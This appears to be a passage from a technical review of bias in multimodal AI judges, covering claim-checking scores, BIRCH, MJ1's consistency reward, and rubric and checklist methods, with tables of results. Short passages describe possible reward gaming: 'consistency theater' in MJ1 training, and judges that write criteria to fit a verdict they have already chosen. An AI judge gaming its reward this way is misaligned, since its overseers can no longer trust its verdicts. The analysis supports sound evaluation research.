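Even a verifier that ignores length can produce a judge with length bias, because longer answers give it more chances to err. Let an answer contain t true claims and f false ones. The verifier wrongly rejects a true claim with probability a and wrongly accepts a false one with probability b. If its errors are independent, then

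expected number accepted = t(1 − a) + f·b

expected share accepted = [ t(1 − a) + f·b ] / (t + f)

chance that all claims pass = (1 − a)^t × b^f

The next table shows these values for four answers with a = 0.05 and b = 0.20. It also shows the expected number of rejected claims, which Yu and colleagues use as a penalty.

| Answer | Share accepted | Number accepted | Chance that all pass | Number rejected |
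|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all true | 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 20 claims, all true | 0.95 | 19.0 | 36% | 1.0 |
| 5 claims, 1 false | 0.80 | 4.0 | 16% | 1.0 |
| 20 claims, 4 false | 0.80 | 16.0 | under 0.1% | 4.0 |

**Requiring every claim to pass** lowers the pass rate of longer answers, even when they are wholly true. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a wholly true answer passes 77% of the time with 5 claims and 36% with 20, and it is more likely to fail than to pass once it has 14 or more. If LLaVA-1.5's 15% error rate applied to true claims, an answer with 11 of them, about the average in the FaithScore study, would pass only 17% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice errors tend to cluster, since a verifier that misses a bicycle in the image will reject all the claims about it, so the pass rate still falls with length but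 less steeply.

Vethiappan and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on 17,901 short sentences about images, where the model had to decide whether the image supported a sentence, contradicted it or left it open. Checking claims in isolation corrected 468 verdicts that the model had got wrong when judging the whole sentence, but introduced errors in 644 that it had got right. Even with only two claims in a sentence, the method did worse than judging the whole sentence. This need not contradict the large gain that Yu and colleagues found, because they compared longer answers and counted errors, so one mistaken rejection did not make a whole response fail.

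**Number accepted.** Counting accepted claims rewards longer responses. Each extra claim raises the expected score by its chance of being accepted, which is 1 − a if it is true and b if it is false, so an invented detail never lowers the score. In the table, the long answer with four false claims gets 16.0, while the short, entirely true one gets 4.75. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports the same effect in text. When its method rewarded facts that recurred across a model's answers but no longer penalised facts that did not, it tended to rank longer responses higher.

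Penalising an answer for each rejected claim favours short answers, because each true claim lowers the score by *a* points on average. The answer with 20 true claims and the answer with four true claims and one false one would each get one rejection on average, so the rule can't separate them. Yu and colleagues countered this by discarding training pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differed by less than one word. A developer who knows *a* could also subtract *a* × (*t* + *f*) from the number of rejections, which would leave an average of 0 for the true answer and 0.75 for the one with an error.

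The expected **share of claims accepted** depends only on the proportion of false claims, which makes this the most neutral of these rules. One weakness is that padding inflates the share. Adding 15 easy true claims to the short answer with one error raises its expected share from 0.80 to 0.91. *Core* (2024) describes this padding in text, along with repeating a fact that is likely to be true, and proposes counting only informative and unique claims. Splitters can also inflate the share by adding trivial claims, even when the response isn't padded. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of a subclaim stating that 12 February 2025 is a date.

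The second weakness is that chance favors the shorter answer. Suppose a judge compares the two wholly true answers and prefers the one with the higher share. Their expected shares are equal, but the short answer gets a perfect score more often, so it wins 50% of the time, the long one wins 22%, and the rest are ties. A judge that uses shares should therefore remove duplicate and trivial claims first, and treat small differences between answers of unequal length as ties.

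### What claim checking misses

The score does not penalize omissions, so a caption that said only "There is a bench" would score 1.0. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting the average answer length next to the score. Detecting omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this list from a detailed human caption and mark each of its claims as supported, contradicted or missing in the model's caption. But *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns that measuring coverage alone would make verbose models look less prone to hallucination simply because they mention more.

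Vague sentences also go unpenalized. Across the six models that Hu and colleagues tested, sentences that neither supported nor contradicted any claim in the human caption made up 10% of the first quarter of a model's caption and 28% of the last. Some of these may be correct details that the human left out, but many resemble the "peaceful place to rest" in the park caption, a phrase that the first step discards without lowering the score.

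**Relations between claims.** Suppose the park contains a red bicycle lying on the grass and a blue one leaning against the bench. The sentence "A red bicycle leans against the bench" is false, but the claims "There is a bicycle", "The bicycle is red" and "The bicycle leans against the bench" could each pass. To try to prevent this, *VisExMEM* (2026) uses a prompt that requires claims to preserve which property belongs to which object, and warns against giving a high score merely because all the objects appear somewhere. Vethiappan and colleagues instead show the verifier all the claims together, as parts of one sentence. This avoided the losses from checking claims separately, but its accuracy of 75.7% was hardly better than the 75.4% from judging the sentence whole.

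Checking whether each claim is true does not test whether the response answers the question. A model asked for the name of the park could reply with the first two sentences of the caption and get full marks without answering. The correct reply, that no name is visible, is also hard to verify because it is a negative claim. Liu and colleagues found that both of their models often gave inconsistent or random answers to questions like "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they could answer the positive version. A splitter should therefore ask whether a name is visible and count "no" as support for the claim.

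A model that verifies its own caption may well repeat its mistakes, such as seeing a bicycle as red when it isn't, however many paraphrases of the claim it receives. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) had five models check claims from their own descriptions of everyday scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B gave its true claims an average "yes" probability of 0.93 and its false ones 0.77. Given a true claim and a false one, it would score the true one higher about 70% of the time. The judge that Kumar and colleagues trained runs a similar risk, because it checks claims against its own earlier description of the image.

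Using the same model to split a response and verify its claims can also let errors through. A model that confuses crows with pigeons might turn a caption's "crows" into "There are pigeons", then confirm that claim against a photograph of pigeons. A separate verifier helps only if it is good enough. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B's claims to CLIP, an older model that scores how well a text matches an image, CLIP ranked the true claim above the false one only about 52% of the time.

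## Does checking the image before judging reduce bias?

Checking claims helps a judge only if the results change its verdicts, and two methods make the check part of the judging. In BIRCH, by Zou and colleagues, the judge corrects both responses against the image before it compares them. This reduced the average informativeness bias of five judges from 45.8 to 35.3 percentage points. In MJ1, by Kumar and colleagues at the company Haize Labs, the judge writes down what the images show and checks each response against its notes. MJ1 lost most of its position bias, but Kumar and colleagues attribute that to a training reward, and they did not measure whether the image check alone reduces any bias.

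### How Zou and colleagues exposed informativeness bias

To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues first had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair. They gave it the question and both answers without the image, and told it to ignore correctness. On 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time. The researchers then split the pairs by whether humans preferred the more or the less informative answer.

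As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with humans on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second. Guessing would have scored about 50% on both, so the detail was misleading GPT-4o in the second group, where it chose the wrong answer almost three times out of four. Removing the image made every judge's bias worse, by up to 18.6 points, so the image was giving them at least some protection.

The measure is valid only if humans who prefer the less informative answer do so because the other one is wrong. Some annotators may have preferred an answer because it was short, and a judge that disagreed with them would look biased even if it had overlooked no error. Zou and colleagues also found many labelling mistakes in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those from other studies.

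### Describing the image is not enough

The simplest way to make a judge check the image first is to have it write a caption, then judge with that caption available. Zou and colleagues tried this with eight judges on the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and average accuracy was 63.2% both with and without the caption. The park bench example shows why the caption didn't help. It described the scene but left out whether a name was visible, so it gave the judge no reason to reject the invented name.

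In another test, the judge also answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 48.9 points, but its accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 65.1%. It had started to reject true details that its own answer didn't mention. In one case, it marked an answer down for correctly stating where a "No Stop" sign stood.

BIRCH gets around this by building the reference out of the answers under comparison:

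1. The judge revises each answer separately. It fixes conflicts with the image and removes claims that the image cannot support, leaving a note to explain why. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
2. It merges the two revised answers into a single text, the "anchor", which should contain every true detail from either answer.
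3. In a second call, it compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one. The image is still available at this point.

In the park bench example, the first step should delete the invented name, and the anchor should state that no name is visible. Answer B would then contradict the anchor, but a true extra detail in either answer would still count in that answer's favour. The extra call roughly doubles the time per verdict, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter judge.

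### How much bias BIRCH removes

The table shows percent agreement with humans on the 2024 benchmark before and after BIRCH. The last column gives the difference in percentage points.

| Judge | More informative answer is better | More informative answer is worse | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
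| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |
| Average | 79.3 → 83.0 | 33.5 → 47.7 | 45.8 → 35.3 |

Zou and colleagues report that BIRCH reduces informativeness bias "by up to 17%" and raises accuracy by up to 9.8%. Both figures are percentage points and come from Llama, whose bias fell by about a third. The average fall in bias was 10.6 points, or 23%. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.9 points across eight judges on the 2024 benchmark and 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench. Length bias also fell, from an average of 22.9 points to 17.0. BIRCH targets informativeness bias, but its final prompt also includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict.

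A lot of bias remains, as the judges still chose the more informative answer slightly more than half the time when it was worse. The signal detection formulas also suggest that bias fell partly because the judges became better at telling the better answer from the worse one. If a vote for the less informative answer counts as a rejection of the other one, BIRCH more than doubled this ability (average discriminability rose from 0.40 to 0.92) but removed less than a fifth of the judges' lean towards detail (the average criterion moved from −0.63 to −0.52). Had GPT-4o improved only in discriminability, its measured bias would still have dropped from 59.0 to about 52 points, nearly half of the actual reduction.

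The lean toward richer answers may persist partly because the final prompt still tells the judge to consider depth, creativity and level of detail along with accuracy.

### The five stages of MJ1

Kumar and colleagues put the whole check into one output. Their judge is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its output has five stages:

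1. **Observations.** The judge describes any images in the prompt and in each response.
2. **Claims.** It lists the checkable claims in both responses.
3. **Verification.** It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the observations.
4. **Evaluation.** It compares the responses on criteria for the task. For image editing, these include whether the edit follows the instruction and whether the rest of the picture is unchanged.
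5. **Scores.** It gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10, and ties are not allowed.

The judge writes its observations first because Kumar and colleagues expect its attention to the image to be strongest at the start. Later stages can use these observations even if that attention has faded. However, both responses are already in the prompt when the judge writes them, so a confident false claim could influence the observations that are supposed to test it.

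Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of the five stages without training by giving the original Qwen model 500 samples from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The table also shows the scores from their main comparison, which uses all 1,000 samples per task.

| Judge and prompt | Samples per task | Image editing | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, open-ended prompt | 500 | 62.4% | 53.4% |
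| Untrained, five-stage prompt | 500 | 66.2% | 55.1% |
| Untrained, main comparison | 1,000 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| MJ1 after training | 1,000 | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The prompt alone added 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on reasoning. If the errors under the two prompts were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, so either gain could be due to chance. The untrained model's scores in the main comparison differ from its open-ended scores by about as much as these gains, and its 57.3% on reasoning there is higher than the 55.1% it got with the five stages.

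Even if the gains are real, claim checking might not have caused them. The five-stage prompt also lists the criteria for each task and tells the judge to look for errors and hallucinations, whereas the open-ended prompt only tells it to compare the responses and choose one. Both figures measure accuracy, and Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the five stages reduced the untrained judge's bias towards the first, longer or more detailed response.

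### What training added

The model first learned to imitate examples of reasoning in the five-stage format. It was then trained with GRPO, which rewards each sampled output relative to others for the same prompt. The data consisted of 38,000 examples of image editing, 20,000 of reasoning and 12,000 of image generation.

MJ1 reached 77.0% overall accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, up from 58.5% for the untrained model and just above the 76.3% of the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. MJ1 was better than Gemini 3 Pro at judging generated and edited images, but worse on reasoning (76.4% to 79.5%) and on responses that mix text with images (73.5% to 76.4%).

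It is unknown how much of that 18.5-point gain comes from checking claims. The paper's appendix gives the training data, learning curves and prompts, but no ablation (a comparison in which one component is removed). Separating the causes would require two more models, one trained on the same examples but allowed to reason freely, and one trained with the five stages but without the consistency reward. The small effect of the prompt suggests that training produced most of the gain, but training may also have taught the model to use the five stages better than it could at first.

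### Rewarding a verdict that follows the response

The consistency reward targets position bias. It extends an idea from Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, who trained text judges and rewarded them for giving the correct verdict in both orders. (They also found that training a judge to score one response at a time mitigated position bias.) In MJ1, each output earns

total reward = format (0 to 0.2) + correctness (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)

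The judge is correct if it gives the higher score to the response that the label favours. To test consistency, the training program swaps the two responses in the prompt and swaps the labels A and B throughout the observations, claims and verification. It then deletes the evaluation and scores, and the judge writes them again. Suppose the judge first gave A an 8 and B a 5. If it now gives the first response a 5 and the second an 8, it still prefers the same response and earns the point. If it gives the first a 7 and the second a 6, it has favoured the first position both times and earns nothing.

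The model produces 32 outputs for each prompt, and the swapped copies bring the group to 64. Training then compares each output's reward with the group's average. If that average is 1.4, a well-formatted output that is correct and consistent gets 2.2, so training makes it more likely. A well-formatted output that is correct but whose preference doesn't invert after the swap gets 1.2, so training makes it less likely. Kumar and colleagues' consistency test requires only that the preference invert, so a well-formatted output with a wrong verdict that inverts would apparently get 1.2 too.

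Without this reward, the model chose A in about two thirds of pairs, although A was better in only half, so at least about one in six of its verdicts must have been wrong. With the reward, it chose A and B nearly equally often.

This is good evidence that the reward reduced the lean towards A during training, but Kumar and colleagues give no exact figures for the change and no flip rate for the finished judge on new data. A judge can choose A and B equally often and still flip frequently. The swap also tests only the last two stages. If the judge described the first response's image more carefully than the second's, the better description would move with the response, and the verdict could invert perfectly while still depending on the original order.

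### Real, shuffled and blank images

Kumar and colleagues argue that the consistency reward also encourages the judge to use the image. They tested this by giving the untrained model the five-stage prompt with the correct images, with images shuffled between samples, and with a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the correct images, lower with the blank square, and lowest with the shuffled images. Accuracy fell close to chance with the shuffled images and with the blank square.

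Their explanation is that a judge with a blank image invents observations that may happen to agree with the responses. With the wrong image, it accurately describes an unrelated scene, which conflicts with nearly every claim. Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar pattern in four open judges, which changed 41% of their verdicts when given a mismatched image but only 24% when given a blank one. Four proprietary judges showed the reverse, changing 57% with a mismatched image and 77% with a blank one. A strong reaction to a blank image may therefore show only that the judge detected missing input. Khanbayov and Kurban raise the same objection to Zou and colleagues' test, which compared accuracy with and without the image.

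The experiment shows that the image affects consistency, but not that rewarding consistency makes a judge examine the image, since the model had not yet received any such reward. The result for the blank square is a reason for doubt, because invented observations produced more consistent verdicts than accurate observations of the wrong scene. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to write a coherent story that is not based on the image but still inverts correctly after the swap, a risk they call "consistency theater." They think this would be difficult, because the model has to commit to its observations before it writes the claims and verdicts, but they do not rule it out. They add that the reward gives no extra incentive to examine the image when the text alone reveals the better response.

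Testing the trained judge on edited images would help settle the question. Khanbayov and Kurban list MJ1 among the judges they have not audited.

### When the judge misreads the image

Both methods rely on the judge's own reading of the image, and neither has a separate way to correct it. Suppose response A correctly calls a bicycle blue and response B calls it red. If MJ1 writes "a red bicycle" in its observations, the verification stage will reject A's true claim and accept B's false one. The judge could look at the images again, but it is instructed to check the claims against its observations.

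The consistency reward does not catch this mistake. When A and B swap positions, the observations stay the same, so the judge prefers B both times, as the reward requires. During training, the correctness reward can penalise the error if the label favours A. Once the judge is in use, there are no labels, so the wrong observation goes uncorrected.

In BIRCH, the same misreading would make the judge "correct" blue to red and put the error into the anchor. Zou and colleagues describe a real case with a chart of TikTok accounts. One answer gave the right number of likes, 5,200 million, and the other gave 5.2 million with a longer explanation. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into its anchor, then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor. It may have misread the chart, or informativeness bias may have affected the correction itself.

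A good anchor isn't always enough either. In another case, the question was what filled a balloon. The anchor's answer was a gas, probably helium, but GPT-4o still preferred a detailed answer that didn't mention what was inside.

BIRCH still helps on average despite such failures, even with weaker models. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the correctness of anchors and original answers. The original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2, anchors from the older LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.7, and anchors from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4. But weaker vision limited the gains. BIRCH raised accuracy on the 2024 benchmark by 3.3 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 9.3 points for GPT-4o.

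The closest measurement of how a wrong first step affects judging comes from work on text. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven judges answer questions themselves, then use their own answers as references for marking another model's answers. How well a judge marked then depended much more on whether it had answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 405B on a set of difficult exam questions, the correlation between answering correctly and marking well rose from 0.28 to 0.57, after controlling for whether the answer being marked was right. On those questions, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could answer more than about half of them. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will differ between datasets. BIRCH may be less affected by a wrong first step, because a correct candidate answer can alert the judge to its own mistake. Still,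 a developer would do well to test how accurately a judge reads the relevant kind of image before making its verdicts depend on that reading.

Checking first could also introduce new errors. A judge that mistakes a blue bicycle for a red one may still pick the right response because it relies more on the text than on what it sees. If it had to follow its observations, it would pick the wrong one. In the test by Park and colleagues, misreadings were behind 14.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's verdicts, but the error rate could exceed that if the judge always followed its observations.

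## Do rubrics and checklists make a judge fairer?

A rubric lists what a response should get credit for, but it cannot improve how well the judge sees the image. Good criteria raise a judge's accuracy, typically by a few points when researchers test the same judge with and without them. Poor criteria can make it less accurate than it would be with no rubric. Most of this research measures accuracy rather than bias. The best test of whether judges apply criteria separately suggests that many form one overall preference and repeat it for every criterion.

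### Three kinds of rubric

Rubrics differ mainly in who writes them and when. The table uses the question about the park's name. The photograph doesn't show the name, and one answer gives a made-up name.

| Kind of rubric | Who writes it | A criterion it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The designers of a benchmark or judge, once for many tasks | Avoids visual and factual errors |
| User-written | The person running the evaluation, for a particular purpose | Admits it when the image does not show the answer |
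| Generated for each instance | A model that has seen the image and question, and sometimes the responses | Is a name visible on the bench? |

Fixed rubrics make scores comparable across tasks. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the criteria that existing benchmarks use and chose five for open-ended tasks: completeness, visual grounding, factuality, creativity and clarity. But a judge using a fixed rubric still has to work out what "factual" means for each photograph. User-written rubrics suit specialised needs. Some judges, such as the open model Prometheus-Vision, learned from rubric-based feedback.

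A model can write a rubric that includes the exact detail that matters, but it may also pick the wrong details. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a prompt that requires each rubric item to cover one relevant point and be based on facts in the image. If a trusted reference answer exists, the model must also confirm that this answer passes every essential item. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the same safeguard.

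### Which biases could criteria reduce?

Length bias is the most obvious bias that a checklist might reduce. Once a response has satisfied all ten items on a checklist, padding it with another paragraph doesn't raise its score. However, a checklist can still favor longer responses, because they have more chances to satisfy each item.

How a rubric or checklist affects informativeness bias depends on what its criteria reward. Completeness and creativity both give credit for saying more, so a response that invents a park name could gain two points on those criteria and lose only one on factuality. A checklist item on whether a name is visible would work against the bias, if the judge looks at the image to answer it.

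Judges seem to show position bias even when given explicit criteria. The text judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first response on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety. After swapping the responses, they kept the same preference in 70.3% of comparisons of overall quality, but in only 62% to 66% of comparisons on a single criterion. Grading responses one at a time avoids this problem, but the order of items within a rubric can also bias scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), some text judges preferred the first score option in the list and others the last. When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also changed the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error for most models.

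Yes-or-no items leave less room for self-preference, though a model that writes the criteria can build its own tastes into them.

General criteria do little to reduce response anchoring, because a judge given the criterion "no hallucination" can still rely on the response's description of the image. Cai and colleagues gave judges the single, clear task of assessing an answer against the visual evidence. The judges still accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when filler text was added instead. To counter anchoring, a rubric probably has to make the judge re-examine the image using a question that does not contain a response's answer.

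### Listing the disagreements first

In *DeltaRubric* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes such questions and then answers them:

1. As the "Disagreement Planner", it compares the two answers and writes a neutral checklist about the points that separate them. If one answer calls a bicycle blue and the other calls it red, a neutral check would be "What colour is the bicycle?"
2. As the "Checklist Verifier", it carries out each check on the image and question, then chooses the better answer.

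DeltaRubric aims to prevent "lazy judging", in which a judge relies on what usually sounds right instead of examining the image. Reinforcement learning trains both roles together. Focusing on where the two answers disagree also saves effort, since details they share cannot decide between them. But the planner may overlook the decisive difference, and DeltaRubric, like BIRCH and MJ1, still depends on the judge's own reading of the image.

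On VL-RewardBench, DeltaRubric scored 22.6 points above the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and 18.8 points above the 8-billion-parameter version. These figures compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they include the effect of training as well as that of the checklist. Isolating the checklist's effect requires a comparison with the same model trained to judge without a rubric. Liu and colleagues report that DeltaRubric largely outperforms standard baselines without rubrics, which suggests that the checklist helps, but its contribution could be far smaller than 22.6 points. MJ1 gained at most 3.8 points from its five-stage prompt, and much more after training.

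*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its judges receive a rubric but no training. The judges choose between two generated or edited images. For each pair in a small human-labelled set, a model writes five rubrics explaining the human preference. It then judges the pair using each rubric, and revises or discards any that don't lead it to the human choice. Finally, a model merges the remaining rubrics into one, which stays fixed for the whole task.

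| Judge | Generated images, without → with rubric | Edited images, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6% → 62.7% | 59.2% → 65.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% → 74.7% | 73.8% → 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1% → 78.9% | 77.4% → 79.2% |

These are accuracies on two tasks from Multimodal RewardBench 2. Across all four benchmarks in the study, the gain ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also reports less position bias. Some of the improvement may come from information in the labelled pairs rather than from explicit criteria. For example, if annotators liked ornate images, the rubric would include that preference and the judge would apply it.

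### Training a rubric by giving it to a second judge

Training usually rewards a judge only for its final verdict, so the judge can choose a winner first and write criteria to fit. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, try to prevent this with a method called Proxy-GRM. Their judge writes a rubric, assesses both responses against it and names a winner. A second model, the proxy, then receives the image, the question, both responses and the rubric, but not the judge's assessment or verdict. If the proxy also picks the response that the human label favours, the rubric earns a point, and otherwise it loses one:

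total reward = verdict (+1 or −1) + rubric (+1 or −1) + ½ × format (0 or 1)

A well-formatted output with the right verdict and a usable rubric therefore scores 2.5. If the verdict is right but the rubric leads the proxy to the wrong response, the output scores 0.5. If both fail, it scores −1.5.

The judge and the proxy both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The proxy is trained on 5,000 examples of how to apply a given rubric and then kept fixed. The judge is first trained to imitate 10,000 worked examples from a larger model, then trained with GRPO. The next table shows what each stage added. Its first row comes from a separate test in which the untrained model judged with rubrics it had generated.

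| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, own rubrics | 36.9% | 71.0% | 40.0% |
| After imitation | 69.5% | 85.2% | 79.4% |
| After GRPO without the rubric reward | 72.2% | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| After GRPO with the rubric reward | 75.2% | 85.6% | 82.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came before the rubric reward was introduced. The reward added 3 points on VL-RewardBench, or about 38 more correct verdicts, and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks.

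VL-RewardBench also has a contamination problem. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), 326 of the benchmark's pairs, about a quarter, overlap with the RLAIF-V training set, one of the sources of Proxy-GRM's training data. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it. On the remaining pairs, the fine-tuned models had no lead. Proxy-GRM's score of 75.2% may therefore be too high. The 3-point difference between the two versions of the judge is more reliable, since both were trained on data from the same sources.

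The judge's accuracy depends on the choice of proxy. With an untrained 3-billion-parameter model as the proxy, accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench was 76.5%, compared with 82.9% without any proxy. Giving the proxy extra reinforcement learning also lowered the judge's score on VL-RewardBench, from 75.2% to 73.4%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a proxy rewarded only for correct verdicts learns to reach them by flawed reasoning, which makes it a noisy test of whether a rubric works.

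They then gave the rubrics to judges that had not helped write them. The table shows the results on VL-RewardBench for UnifiedReward-SFT, an existing reward model.

| Source of the rubric | Accuracy of UnifiedReward-SFT |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 66.1% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.0% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.3% |
| UnifiedReward-SFT itself | 63.6% |
| Proxy-GRM without the rubric reward | 67.8% |
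| Proxy-GRM with the rubric reward | 69.9% |

This is good evidence that Proxy-GRM's rubrics are useful to other judges. A poor rubric can also make a judge much worse, since the criteria from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model lowered UnifiedReward-SFT's score by 17 points.

A rubric that transfers well can still be unfair. The proxy test rewards whatever leads to the labelled winner. If the labels tend to favour richer answers, a criterion such as "offers vivid detail" will pass the test and spread informativeness bias to every judge that uses it. A rubric written after reading both responses can also reveal the verdict, for instance by listing a detail that only one of them mentions.

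### Essential facts and a gate

After a judge marks each item, the marks must be combined into a score. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PerceptionRubrics* that averaging the marks hides serious mistakes. They give the example of a financial table, where one wrong digit can make a description useless even if everything else is right.

Wei and colleagues' benchmark tests captions of 1,038 crowded or detailed images against 10,718 yes-or-no criteria. Three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8) described each image, then ranked and rewrote one another's descriptions. The researchers discarded images if the models could not agree on the best description, and human experts checked the rest. Gemini 3 Pro turned the resulting reference captions into two lists for each image. The "Must-Right" list has about four items, which cover the essential facts. The "Easy-Wrong" list has about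 six, which cover details that other models had got wrong or left out.

The scoring rule treats the essential facts as a gate:

score = 0, if the caption fails any Must-Right item

score = share of Easy-Wrong items passed, otherwise

Suppose a photograph of a park has four essential facts: a bench stands beside a path, two pigeons are on the path, a bicycle leans against the bench, and the bicycle is blue. Six other items cover small details, such as the number of slats in the bench. Caption A calls the bicycle red but gets every small detail right. Caption B gets all the essential facts right and half of the small details.

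| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Essential facts passed | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Small details passed | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Average over all ten items | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Gated score | 0 | 0.50 |

Averaging ranks Caption A first, while the gate ranks Caption B first. Whether one wrong colour should be enough to fail a caption depends on the purpose, so a large part of the judgment is deciding which facts are essential.

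The gate resembles the rule that every claim in a response must pass, which penalises long responses. Here the number of essential items depends on the image, so a longer caption doesn't have to pass more checks. Marking errors still add up across the essential items, but there are only about four such items.

The rest of the score could still favour length, since a caption that mentions more is more likely to cover the small details, and an invented object that appears on neither list doesn't lower the score. Wei and colleagues checked for this by correlating caption length with score, and found no significant correlation for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.08) and a weak positive one for Kimi K2.6 (0.17). This is encouraging, but complicated images may produce captions that are both longer and less accurate, which would hide a reward for length. Padding the same captions and scoring them again would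 test for length bias more directly.

The judge in this benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B, compares the caption with the written criteria without needing to see the image. This protects it from misreading the image but also prevents it from noticing mistakes in the criteria. When Wei and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-5.5, scores rose by about 6 points and the ranking of three test models stayed the same. The three models were far apart in ability, so most reasonable judges would have ranked them the same way.

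The benchmark also ranked five models in the same order as Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Five models are too few to tell us much about how well it ranks models of similar quality.

Self-preference might enter through the criteria. The top four places went to Seed and Gemini models, and earlier models from both families had helped write the reference captions. The top models may simply have better visual perception, and OpenAI's models did not benefit in the same way. GPT-5.2 also helped write the captions, yet GPT-5.4 scored 60.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.2%, compared with about 70% for the leaders. Rewriting the criteria with a model from another family would show how much the choice of author affects the scores.

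### Do judges keep the criteria apart?

A rubric with five criteria is useful only if the judge can assess each one separately. Xiong and colleagues built Multi-Crit to test whether judges can do this. It contains 425 image tasks, each with two responses, and 1,425 human preferences, each on a single criterion. Nine doctoral students labelled the data, with three assigned to each sample. In 315 of the tasks, one response was better on some criteria and worse on others.

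The judge sees one criterion per prompt, so it cannot simply repeat a verdict that it has just written. Accuracy on single criteria does not reveal whether it tells them apart, as this invented example shows:

| | Completeness | Creativity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans prefer | A | A | B |
| Judge P prefers | A | A | A |
| Judge Q prefers | A | B | B |

Both judges are right on two criteria out of three, but Judge P has ignored the trade-off. Three further measures bring out the difference:

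- *Pluralistic accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the judge gets every criterion right. Both judges fail here.
- *Trade-off sensitivity* applies to tasks where the human preferences conflict. It is the share in which the judge gives different winners for at least one pair of conflicting criteria. Judge Q does so and Judge P does not.
- *Conflict matching rate* is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both sides right. The example has two such pairs, completeness with factuality and creativity with factuality. Judge Q matches the first pair and Judge P matches neither.

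Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows some of the results on the open-ended tasks, in percent. The last three models are critics fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the bottom row shows roughly what tossing a coin for each criterion would score.

| Judge | Single criteria, average | Pluralistic accuracy | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 32.8 | 64.6 | 43.1 |
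| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 29.8 | 62.6 | 38.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1 | 30.4 | 64.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 17.3 |
| R1-Reward | 55.8 | 17.7 | 45.6 | 20.4 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 39.3 | 18.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 10 | 50 or more | 25 |

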